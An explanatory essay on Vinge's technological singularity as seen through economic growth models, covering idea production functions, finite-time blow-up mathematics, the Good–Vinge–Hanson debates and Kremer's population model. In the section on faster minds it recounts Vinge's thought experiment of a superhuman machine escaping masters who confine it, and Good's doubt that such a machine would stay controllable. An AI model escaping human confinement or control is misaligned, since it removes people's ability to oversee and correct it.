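# Vinge's technological singularity in models of economic growth

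## What the question is, and the growth theory it needs

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people take over the work of making progress. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in 1993 that change would then become much faster and far harder to predict. Economists ask a narrower question, which is whether economic growth would accelerate if machines could do the work that produces progress, and whether that acceleration would have any limit. There is some reason for doubt, since income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 2% a year for 150 years, even with the arrival of electricity, the car and the computer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, starts from that record and still thinks faster growth is quite possible if machines come to do every task that people do, though he expects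 the tasks that are hard to automate to delay it.

### Output, inputs and technology

Output is the total value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises from one year to the next. Because growth compounds, a rate is often easier to grasp as a doubling time, which at low rates is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, in years. The International Monetary Fund expects world output to grow 3.1% in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, output doubles in about 23 years. At 2% it doubles in 35 years, and at 30% in a little over two and a half years.

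*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines "explosive growth" as growth of 30% a year, roughly ten times today's rate. World output must exceed its highest level in any earlier year by 30%, so a rebound after a disaster does not count. Exponential growth, by contrast, is growth at any constant percentage rate. Growth of 2% a year is exponential, and over 150 years it makes an economy about nineteen times as large.

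A production function is an equation for the output that an economy gets from its inputs. The version that economists use most often, the Cobb–Douglas function, is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. If competing firms pay each input what one more unit of it adds to output, α also equals the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital. In rich countries that has long been about a third.

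Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, but with α at one third, doubling capital alone raises it by only 26%, since the same workers have twice the equipment to look after. An economy therefore cannot grow indefinitely by saving and buying more of the same machines, because each addition raises output by less than the one before, while a constant fraction of the whole stock wears out each year. Labour sets the limit because workers, unlike machines, cannot be built from last year's output, so machines that could do the workers' jobs would remove that limit.

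The other way around the limit is to raise A, the level of technology. Statisticians can't observe technology directly, so they infer it from the output that inputs don't explain, and call the result total factor productivity, or TFP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in American private business outside farming, capital input grew 2.7% in 2025 and labour input grew 1.1%. Weighted by their shares of total cost, combined inputs grew 1.7%. Output grew 2.6%, which leaves TFP growth of 0.8% (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding). TFP has grown by an average of 0.9% a year since 1987.

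TFP is a rough measure of invention. The Bureau says it combines technological change with gains in efficiency, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses. The Bureau also counts software and research spending as capital input, so TFP leaves out part of what a new technology contributes.

### Why ideas differ from machines

Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. *Paul Romer* (Jones 2019), a review of the work for which Romer shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics, illustrates this with oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and a little sugar that saves children with severe diarrhoea. Each packet of salts treats only one child, but the recipe works for every child in the world and is not used up.

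To double its production of computers, a firm can build a second factory with equivalent workers and materials. It does not need to invent the computer again. Doubling the physical inputs is therefore enough to double output, and doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it. In the production function above, output rises fourfold. Economists call this increasing returns to inputs and ideas taken together, and most models of runaway growth depend on it.

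New ideas need a source, and growth theory represents it with an idea production function:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

The left side, dA/dt, is the rate at which technology improves. R is research effort: people, and whatever machines can do in their place. The exponent λ (lambda) captures how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, twice the effort yields twice the flow of new ideas; if λ is 0.5 it yields only 41% more, because teams duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns to research, or how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a growth rate:

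growth rate of technology = R^λ / A^β

In Romer's original model, β is 0, so a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth. Jones rejects that value because research effort has risen enormously over the past century while productivity growth has stayed roughly level. A given amount of effort must therefore produce a smaller percentage improvement than it used to, which means that β is positive. If β and λ are both 1, for instance, every doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can produce. When β is positive, growth continues only as long as research effort keeps rising, and it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of that effort. If β were below 0, past discoveries would make each further percentage gain easier, and even a fixed number of researchers would produce ever faster growth.

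In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the same equation to AI research, where A is the efficiency of algorithms. They use it to dispute the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 inference that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an "intelligence explosion". Under full automation, better technology raises research effort, which improves technology again, but β works in the opposite direction. Whether an explosion follows depends on which effect is larger.

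### When one input can replace another

The Cobb–Douglas function includes an assumption about how easily machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2; if they use only 0.5% more, it is 0.5. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) gives the example of left and right shoes, which have an elasticity of zero because nobody would buy extra left shoes, however cheap they were. Food has a low elasticity with other goods, and people spent a smaller share of their income on it as it became plentiful. The share spent on factory goods rose as they became plentiful, because they have a high elasticity with handmade goods.

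The effect on output is large. Take an economy with one worker, a growing number of machines and fixed technology, and let the two inputs count equally. For any elasticity σ (sigma) other than 1, output is

Y = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and for an elasticity of exactly 1 it is the square root of K × L. All three economies below start from an output of 1 with a single machine.

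| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 machines | Output with 10,000 machines | Capital share with 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | just under 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | 91% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never pass 2, however many machines there are. The lone worker limits output and receives nearly all the income, because labour is scarce. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe this kind of production as limited by its weakest links. At an elasticity of 1, output has no ceiling, but it grows only tenfold for each hundredfold increase in machines. At an elasticity of 2, the worker hardly matters, because output approaches a quarter of the number of machines and would be positive with no worker at all.

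In the rewritten version of their review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than 1, so today's economy is not in the bottom row. They treat the central question about AI as whether and when it will make capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth. The same measure applies inside a laboratory, where it describes how well, if at all, computing power can replace researchers.

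### Three paths that share a name

If AI raises growth, the mildest result is exponential growth at a higher constant rate, such as 5% a year instead of 3%. Under accelerating growth, which economists also call superexponential, the rate keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. In a Type I growth explosion, the rate rises without bound but remains finite at every date. In a Type II growth explosion, output reaches infinity at a definite date, which makes it a finite-time singularity in the mathematical sense. Writers have called all of these a "singularity", and a forecaster who names a year for it may mean either the start of a Type I explosion or the end point of a Type II.

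A short equation produces the finite-time singularity:

dy/dt = c × y^(1+ε)

Here y is output or technology, c is a positive constant that sets the pace, and ε (epsilon) is the feedback from the level of y to its own growth. Dividing by y shows that the growth rate is c × y^ε. If ε is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If ε is positive, the rate rises as y rises. To solve that case, collect the y terms on one side,

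y^(−(1+ε)) dy = c dt

and integrate from the start, when y equals y0, up to time t:

y^(−ε) = y0^(−ε) − ε × c × t

The left side shrinks towards zero as y grows. The right side falls in a straight line and hits zero at the date

t* = 1 / (ε × c × y0^ε)

at which y is infinite. Aghion and colleagues give the same formula for the case where c is 1. Since c × y0^ε is simply the growth rate at the start, the date equals 1 divided by the product of ε and the initial growth rate.

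The result is easier to understand in terms of doubling times. When ε is 1, each doubling of y also doubles its growth rate, so every doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

For a slower example, let y0 = 1, c = 0.03 and ε = 0.5. Growth begins at 3% a year, and the blow-up date is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67, years away. The table compares this path with steady growth at 5% and with a Type I path on which the growth rate starts at 3% and itself grows by 2% a year. Growth compounds continuously in all three, and the growth rate at each date is in brackets.

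| Year | Steady 5% | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |
| 20 | 2.7 | 2.1 (4.5%) | 2.0 (4.3%) |
| 40 | 7.4 | 6.3 (6.7%) | 6.3 (7.5%) |
| 60 | 20 | 32 (10%) | 100 (30%) |
| 66 | 27 | 61 (11%) | 10,000 (300%) |
| 100 | 148 | 14,500 (22%) | no value |

After forty years the two accelerating economies are the same size, and both are still smaller than the one with steady growth. Even with perfect data for those four decades, it would be hard to tell a path with an end date from one without. The end date is also very sensitive to the exponent ε, so forecasting it requires an accurate estimate of ε. Halving ε to 0.25 moves the date from 67 years to 133, and an ε of 0.1 moves it to 333.

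The dispute is over whether ε is positive in the real economy. If research effort is constant, the idea production function is this same equation with ε equal to −β, so the evidence that β is positive rules out a blow-up. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument for a positive ε depends on machines replacing labour, so that every input can be bought with output. With increasing returns, adding inputs then raises output more than proportionally, and the extra output can be spent on still more inputs.

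An equation no longer describes the world at the point where it gives an infinite value. Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules out both infinite output and endless exponential growth. They think an economy could follow one of these growth paths for a while, until land, energy or another once-plentiful input becomes scarce. In the worked example, the equation would fail well before output becomes infinite, because by year 66 it has output doubling in about ten weeks, less time than it takes to build a power station. The exponent may also change along the way. Cunningham and colleagues expect this in AI research, where easy improvements can run out while hard ones hold up the rest, and they call the resulting burst of acceleration a growth spurt.

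## What Vinge claimed, and how much of it a model can hold

Vinge explained in 1998 that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it means a point at which a simple, smooth description fails and a more complicated one is needed. He never expected anything to become infinite, and he admitted that the suggestion of infinity was the word's greatest weakness as a label. His thesis is about minds and gives no figure for the growth of output, but some of its premises have close counterparts in growth theory.

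### From von Neumann and Good to Vinge

The word "singularity" appeared in print in connection with technological progress 25 years before Vinge used it. In *John von Neumann* (1958), Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on early electronic computers. They had discussed the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam reported no mechanism or date, and he did not connect the idea with thinking machines. He described the conversation just after mentioning von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science.

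I. J. Good supplied a mechanism, which he first described partly in terms of cost. Good (1962) reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He thought science would develop explosively at that stage.

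The better-known version comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. His argument has a gap, since each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

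Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In an extract in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compares the arrival of greater intelligences to the centre of a black hole, which nobody could see into. He described this as a problem for novelists, who would need a nuclear war in between to set a story more than a century ahead in a world that was still intelligible.

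He gave the full thesis ten years later, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- a computer could become superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network, together with its users, could "wake up";
- the link between people and computers could become so close that the users count as superhuman;
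- biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect.

All of these except the biological route depend on better computer hardware. Vinge inferred from the steady progress of hardware over the previous decades that the event would come within thirty years, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In a later talk, Vinge (2010) kept to those dates and argued that the wide range of projects that might lead to the event was among the strongest reasons to expect it.

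Vinge quoted both von Neumann and Good in his 1993 essay and disagreed with each on one point. He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress carried very far. For Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence", and without it the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but not its most disturbing consequences. Good had said the machine would be humanity's "last invention" only if it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge answered that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The two men were closer on unpredictability. Good had already written that the explosion would transform society in an "unimaginable way", and he declined to guess what principles later machines would use, since other machines would design them.

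Vinge's criterion for the singularity is superhuman intelligence, so the singularity and explosive economic growth could each occur without the other. If machines no more intelligent than people made output grow by 30% a year, growth would be explosive but Vinge's criterion would not be met. A superhuman mind would meet the criterion, but growth might not become explosive, at least for a time, if the mind's discoveries took decades to affect output.

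### The argument, premise by premise

Vinge did not number his premises, but the 1993 essay depends on four.

| Premise | Vinge's grounds for it | Counterpart in a growth model |
|---|---|---|
| People can create minds more intelligent than their own | The trend in hardware, and four separate routes | None; the modeller assumes a date, or a share of tasks that machines can do |
| Such minds speed up progress | People adapt faster than natural selection, and machines could simulate faster than people | A rise in research effort, R |
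| Progress includes making still better minds, on ever shorter timescales | He saw no reason why it would not | Feedback from technology to research effort |
| The result escapes existing models | The distance between people and animals | None |

Vinge also argued that if the singularity can happen, it will. He thought every advance in automation brought such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a government forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got it first. Growth models usually include a version of this incentive, since their firms adopt any machine that is cheaper than the worker it replaces.

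Whether people can build superhuman minds is a question for engineers and neuroscientists, and in 1993 even the hardware requirement was uncertain by a factor of millions. Vinge described a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines. Most participants expected hardware to match the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years from 1992, it would close the thousandfold gap in about 20 years, by 2012, and the ten-billionfold gap in about 66 years, by 2058, and only the earlier date lies inside Vinge's window.

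Vinge thought that with the larger shortfall, the singularity might never come. Hardware would stop improving because people could not automate the design work that further improvement required. In the idea production function, this corresponds to a positive β and a research effort that has stopped rising. But his argument in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* requires exponential growth in hardware to last only long enough for people to create their successors.

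Vinge supported the claim that such minds would speed up progress with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection tests each variation by letting animals live or die. People can simulate a course of action in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would produce a change as large as the one from animals to people. The analogy gives a reason to expect faster problem-solving and an idea of how much faster, but it doesn't cover how fast an economy could build what the solutions call for.

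Of Vinge's claims, the one about ever shorter timescales is the closest to an equation, but several equations fit it. Suppose that each generation of machines is twice as capable as the one before, and that the first takes a year to design its successor. If each later step takes half as long as the previous one, there is a finite-time singularity after two years. If the steps instead take a year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, each is still shorter than the last, but their sum has no limit. The first hundred generations take 5.2 years and the first ten thousand take 9.8. Growth accelerates for ever, but capability does not become infinite at any date, as in a Type I explosion. If the steps shrink towards a minimum of six months, perhaps because a chip factory cannot work any faster, growth accelerates for a while and then settles at a very high constant rate.

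Vinge's wording fits all of these paths. He called the process an "exponential runaway", although strictly exponential growth has a constant percentage rate.

### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhumanity while arguing that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine. "Weak superhumanity" is an advantage of speed alone. To illustrate it, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. A prisoner's year of planning would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and the prisoner would surely find a way out. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind. To argue that speed could not produce it, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence assumed the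 weak form, but that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong one.

Growth theory can easily represent weak superhumanity. A machine that does a researcher's work adds to research effort, R, as another researcher would. Faster researchers should be worth more than extra ones. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times the flow of ideas. If the same researchers thought a hundred times as fast, the flow could rise a hundredfold, since each of them could still read what the others had just found and avoid duplicating it. But the full increase would require their experiments to run a hundred times as fast too.

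A single increase in researchers' speed does not make growth accelerate. Suppose β is 1 and a fixed group of researchers improves technology by 1% a year. If they begin to think and experiment ten times as fast, growth jumps to 10% a year. After ten years, technology has doubled and its growth rate has halved to 5%. After ninety years, technology is ten times as advanced as at the start, and growth is back at 1%. The growth rate keeps rising only if better technology keeps making the researchers faster or more numerous, so runaway growth depends on the premise about ever better minds.

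The strong form is much harder to put into an equation, because no number of human researchers could do the work of a strongly superhuman mind, just as no number of dogs could do a geometer's. If one superhuman mind is modeled as a million researchers, then a million researchers could replace it, and it is only weakly superhuman. Another option is to change the exponents. A mind that chose its problems better than people do might duplicate less work, which would mean a higher λ, or run into diminishing returns later, which would mean a lower β. This seems a better representation, but there is no evidence for estimating either exponent, because no such mind has ever existed.

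Most growth models therefore represent AI as additional or faster workers. This may be enough for questions about output. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument for explosive growth requires machines that can replace workers, but they don't have to understand anything that people cannot. Such models leave out this greater-than-human understanding, which Vinge considered essential.

By 1998 Vinge found a more moderate picture increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, and might draw on an extraordinarily good "intuition" that coordinated vast amounts of information outside its awareness. He compared it to the small conscious part of a human mind, which also depends on much that happens unconsciously.

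### What should appear beforehand

Vinge expected warning signs before the singularity, several of them economic. In 1993 he wrote that automation would replace higher and higher levels of work, and that a steadily smaller elite would do the truly productive work. Old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. He also expected ideas to spread ever faster, so that even radical ones soon became commonplace. People in other creative fields would begin to have the same trouble imagining the future as science-fiction writers.

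In 1998 Vinge made the signs more specific. Unemployment would count only if it persisted and didn't just reflect jobs moving between sectors. Another sign was that the most effective research organisations would no longer suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. This is perhaps the most useful sign for a growth model, because it would mean that the supply of people no longer limited R. Economists can look for some of these changes in data on jobs and productivity.

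He also asked what people would see if no singularity was coming. He thought the most likely barrier was software, and he half-seriously proposed a law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". (Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.) Under Murphy's Counterpoint, the maximum effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness. If a system scores 10 on some scale, a thousandfold improvement in hardware might raise the score to 20, and another thousandfold improvement would raise it only to 30. Hardware could improve exponentially while the growth rate of what people did with it fell towards zero. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he pointed out that he had no measure of software's effectiveness.

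In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge turned this into a scenario he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". Software projects that try to exploit powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly. Customers lose interest in hardware that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow their plans for better chips, and Moore's Law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. Materials research then stagnates too, partly because it lacks new generations of computers. In economic terms, this is a feedback loop running in reverse, with weak demand reducing investment and low investment holding back technology. Vinge still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future.

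### The 1998 discussion

Robin Hanson, an economist who also built growth models of long-run history and of machine labour, tried to define the thesis precisely. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he invited 34 people to comment on the thesis. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology.

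Vinge reduced his position to two points. The first was that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years. The second was that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past ones. Neither point concerns the speed of progress. Vinge did expect a near-vertical rise in progress, but he called it "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence.

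Hanson had little quarrel with the description "qualitatively less understandable", but he objected to the timing. In *Singularity* (1998), he observed that most thoughtful people would grant that their descendants might create superhuman machines and an unimaginable world over the next billion years, whereas Vinge expected the machines within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that. As far as Hanson could tell, the only support for this timing was the analogy with evolution, which he paraphrased as a rule that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He saw two problems with the rule, if growth in world output was a fair measure of progress. Growth had increased greatly over the last hundred thousand years, up to about a century ago, with no change in the speed of human brains. Over the last century, computer processors had become far faster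 without much increase in growth.

These facts refute a model in which growth depends on speed alone. They are weaker evidence against the idea production function, where R depends on the number of researchers as well as on how fast they think. A larger population could have raised R without any change in human brains, and machines able to do research would raise it again. Faster computers may have had little effect because they did only a few of the tasks in research, and people still did the rest at the old pace.

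The software developer Hal Finney gave a similar answer. In a selection of the list messages by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he suggested that computers might have to pass a threshold before they affected growth. The total computing power of machines was still small compared with that of all human brains, but on the trends of the time it would dominate within a few decades. If machines also had human-like methods of solving problems, the world's problem-solving ability might rise in proportion. Hanson replied that this gave "maybe a doubling time of every two years", which he was not sure was fast enough for Vinge. Doubling every two years is growth of 41% a year, a rate that economists now treat as extreme and that exceeds the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

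Finney also doubted that economic growth was the right measure. He thought laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them, and that tension between people who pushed ahead and people who held back might end in violence. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could implement, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long been one limit on growth.

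How much this delay would restrain growth depends on its form. Suppose that each year society closes a tenth of the gap between the technology in its laboratories and the technology in use. If laboratory technology grows by 2% a year, technology in use settles at five-sixths of the laboratory level. If laboratory technology grows by 50% a year, technology in use settles at a sixth of the laboratory level, but in time it also grows by 50% a year. With this kind of delay, faster laboratory progress leaves society further behind the laboratories but doesn't cap its growth. A cap would require a maximum pace at which people can change how they live and work, however large the backlog of unused technology.

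The only argument for a runaway that resembled an explicit equation came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Hanson quoted a passage of his in which computers as capable as people take two years to double computer speeds. The faster machines take one year to double speeds again, then six months, and so on, so computing power reaches infinity four years after the start. Hanson objected that hardware doubling times had not fallen in proportion to the number of developers, and that nobody would expect twice as many developers next year to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a plausible scenario. He still expected a very fast transition, because improvements in the quality of thought would add to improvements in speed.

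Vinge gave only rough odds on timing. He ranked a "very hard takeoff" as the most likely outcome, followed by no singularity at all because programmers never learned to manage complexity. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he defined a soft takeoff as a transition that takes years, perhaps without an agreed beginning or end, while a hard takeoff might take hours. He based that possibility on the speed of malicious software and on the rise of humans among the animals, in an essay for *IEEE Spectrum* quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity*.

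Standard growth models cannot represent the hard version, because in them capital accumulates over years, and a takeoff that lasted an afternoon would end before anyone could build a factory. By the end of the exchange, Hanson had concluded that Vinge's concept amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans", with opinions about dates and speed that Vinge would not elaborate or defend. That seems fair to the two-point restatement, but Vinge committed himself to more in the 1993 essay. Later growth models are mostly attempts to supply the analysis of speed that Hanson had asked for.

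### Modelling what nobody can foresee

Vinge sometimes spoke as if nobody could foresee what greater minds will do, which may make a model of the world they create seem pointless. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted by Elon University, he said that after the creation of smarter machines "things are completely unknowable". In a 2007 talk, he said that events after the singularity would be as far beyond people as opera is beyond a flatworm, and that long-term thinking was therefore almost by definition impractical. In a 2001 interview quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he gave the reason that the creative impetus would no longer come from people.

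Hanson thought the word "unknowable" had done harm by discouraging capable people from thinking past a certain point. He argued that a creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, even if slowly. Vinge replied that he had no decisive counter-argument, only an intuition that the stronger claim of unknowability was right. But he defended speculation about superhumans as fun and, in a soft takeoff, "a matter of life and death".

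Finney started from the usual analogy, in which posthumans are to people as people are to insects. Insects probably understand nothing, Finney noted, but their instincts contain a working model of the world. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, some of which would otherwise catch it, and lice and cockroaches thrive around people. These models are simple but work at their own level of detail. People might similarly predict some aspects of posthuman behaviour without understanding posthuman thought.

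Growth models such as Romer's describe how quickly new ideas appear and how they affect output, without specifying what the ideas are. An economist in 1900 could have written an equation for the growth of output without being able to describe a transistor. Not knowing what superhuman minds would discover therefore does not by itself prevent economists from modelling how fast the economy would grow.

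A stronger reply to Vinge is that scarcity, competition and selection would still constrain such minds. The case for scarcity is the best, because any mind needs energy and matter, and whatever it uses for one purpose is not available for another. The physicist Michael Nielsen gave examples of clear goals that remain out of reach, and Vinge accepted them. A modeller can therefore include resource limits in an equation with some confidence, whatever the minds are like.

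Competition is less certain to survive. Vinge's argument that nobody can prevent the singularity relies on rivalry between firms and between states, so a model that assumes competition up to the event is consistent with his argument. The assumption holds afterwards only if at least two rivals remain. If a single system controlled everything, an economist could learn little from prices and wages, because nobody would be bidding against anyone else.

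Selection favours whatever persists and makes more of itself, so it requires distinct units. Vinge doubted that minds would remain distinct once they could copy and merge parts of themselves. Years later he asked what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era, and thought this might be the most important issue for anyone hoping that the era would turn out well in the long run. A similar difficulty arises in growth models, where the modeller has to decide what counts as one worker, owner or consumer.

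The reply therefore refutes the claim that nothing can be known, but it provides only constraints, not numbers. A growth model's results depend on values such as β, λ and the elasticity of substitution, all of which economists have estimated in an economy run by people. If superhuman minds changed those values, the model could give the wrong answer even if its equation kept the same form. The meaning of output is also insecure, because statisticians value goods at the prices buyers pay. Vinge remarked in 1998 that, in a slide towards the singularity, anyone arguing from economic return would have to consider who, or what, was getting the return. An economy that grew by 40% a year to serve purposes no person shared would meet the definition of explosive growth but might leave people no better off.

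These difficulties are smallest before superhuman minds exist, when people still own the firms, buy the goods and do part of the research. Vinge made the same distinction in 2010. He said that since his first essay, no one had learned more about the world after the singularity, but he thought the years leading up to it should be "a more tractable question".

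## Long-run history: one accelerating curve or several steady eras

World output now grows by about 3% a year. Just after 10,000 BC, population grew by less than 0.01% a year, and output probably did too. If growth has sped up gradually since then, a further acceleration would continue a very old pattern. If it jumped once or twice and was otherwise steady, the last two centuries are a better guide to the next few decades, at least until something causes another jump.

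### The curve that ended on 13 November 2026

Most animals compete harder as their numbers rise, so a crowded population grows more slowly. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people are an exception, because they can communicate and form coalitions against nature. The three men and women of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the curve

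N = (1.79 × 10^11) / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ (tau) is the number of years left before N becomes infinite. The typical error was about 7%. In the equation for a finite-time singularity, this corresponds to an ε of almost exactly 1, so the growth rate is proportional to population. Mathematicians call the curve a hyperbola, and economists call the pattern hyperbolic growth.

The best estimate of the final date was late 2026, give or take five and a half years. Von Foerster and his colleagues settled on Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) describes the formula as tongue-in-cheek, but they were seriously arguing for holding families to just over two children.

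The forecast date, Friday, November 13, 2026, has now passed. The curve gives about 205 billion people at the start of 2026, when the real number was a little over 8 billion. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Population size took much longer to fall behind the curve. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) found that it was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, so a test based on population size would have supported the forecast 26 years after growth began to slow.

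The failure refutes the assumption that a relationship that had held for two thousand years would hold for another sixty-six. It also shows that a close fit to past data is weak evidence for a forecast. It does not refute the claim that larger populations grew faster in the past, or rule out the same pattern in something other than population. In October 2026, a month before the predicted date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) observed in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that hyperbolic growth had returned as a hypothesis about software.

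### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the hyperbola an economic explanation. Suppose that people work a fixed amount of land, so that output is

Y = A × P^(1−θ)

where A is technology, P is population and θ (theta) is the share of income that goes to landowners. Doubling the number of farmers on the same land less than doubles the harvest. Income per person, Y/P, equals A × P^(−θ) and falls as population rises.

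Kremer then follows Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows when people have more than they need to survive and shrinks when they have less. Income per person therefore keeps returning to a fixed level, m, and population is whatever number the technology can support at that income:

P = (A/m)^(1/θ)

Population therefore grows 1/θ times as fast as technology. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of θ. At that value, a 1% improvement in technology eventually increases population by about 3% but leaves income per person unchanged.

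The remaining step concerns ideas. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the invention, technology grows at a rate proportional to population:

growth rate of A = g × P

Here g measures how inventive each person is. This is the idea production function with the whole population as research effort, λ equal to 1 and β equal to 0. Putting the two growth rates together gives

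growth rate of P = (g/θ) × P

which is von Foerster's hyperbola. A population twice as large grows twice as fast.

Jones rejects a β of 0 for the modern economy, but Kremer shows that growth can accelerate without it. With general values of λ and β, the growth rate of population is proportional to P^(λ−θβ), so growth accelerates as long as λ is greater than θβ. If θ is one third and λ is 1, this holds for any β below 3. Growth can accelerate even if ideas become much harder to find, because each improvement in technology more than proportionally increases the number of people looking for the next one.

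Kremer also found one pair of values that fits both the distant past and the present. With λ at 6/5 and β at 3/5, the exponent λ−θβ is exactly 1, as the population data suggest. In a modern economy where population grows by 1% a year regardless of technology, the same values give technology growth of 2% a year (λ/β times 1%). With the same equation for ideas, growth accelerates if better technology produces more people and settles at a steady rate if it doesn't.

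### Kremer's evidence

Kremer tested the prediction on world population from one million BC to 1990. His figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 came from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Over 37 intervals, the annual growth rate in percent was about 0.52 times the population in billions, and this line accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Dropping everything before 200 BC hardly changed the slope. Neither did weighting long intervals more heavily, although the line then accounted for only 62% of the variation. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

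The growth rate might also rise because technology makes further technology easier to invent, regardless of how many people there are. That would require a β of about −3, which Kremer rules out with post-war data. Technology roughly doubled in that period, so with such a β it would have ended up growing eight times as fast, but no such acceleration occurred.

Kremer's other test compares places that could not share ideas. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If the regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have progressed faster. The table gives their position around 1500, just after Columbus, along with the densities Kremer calculated after calibrating the model to the Old World.

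| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

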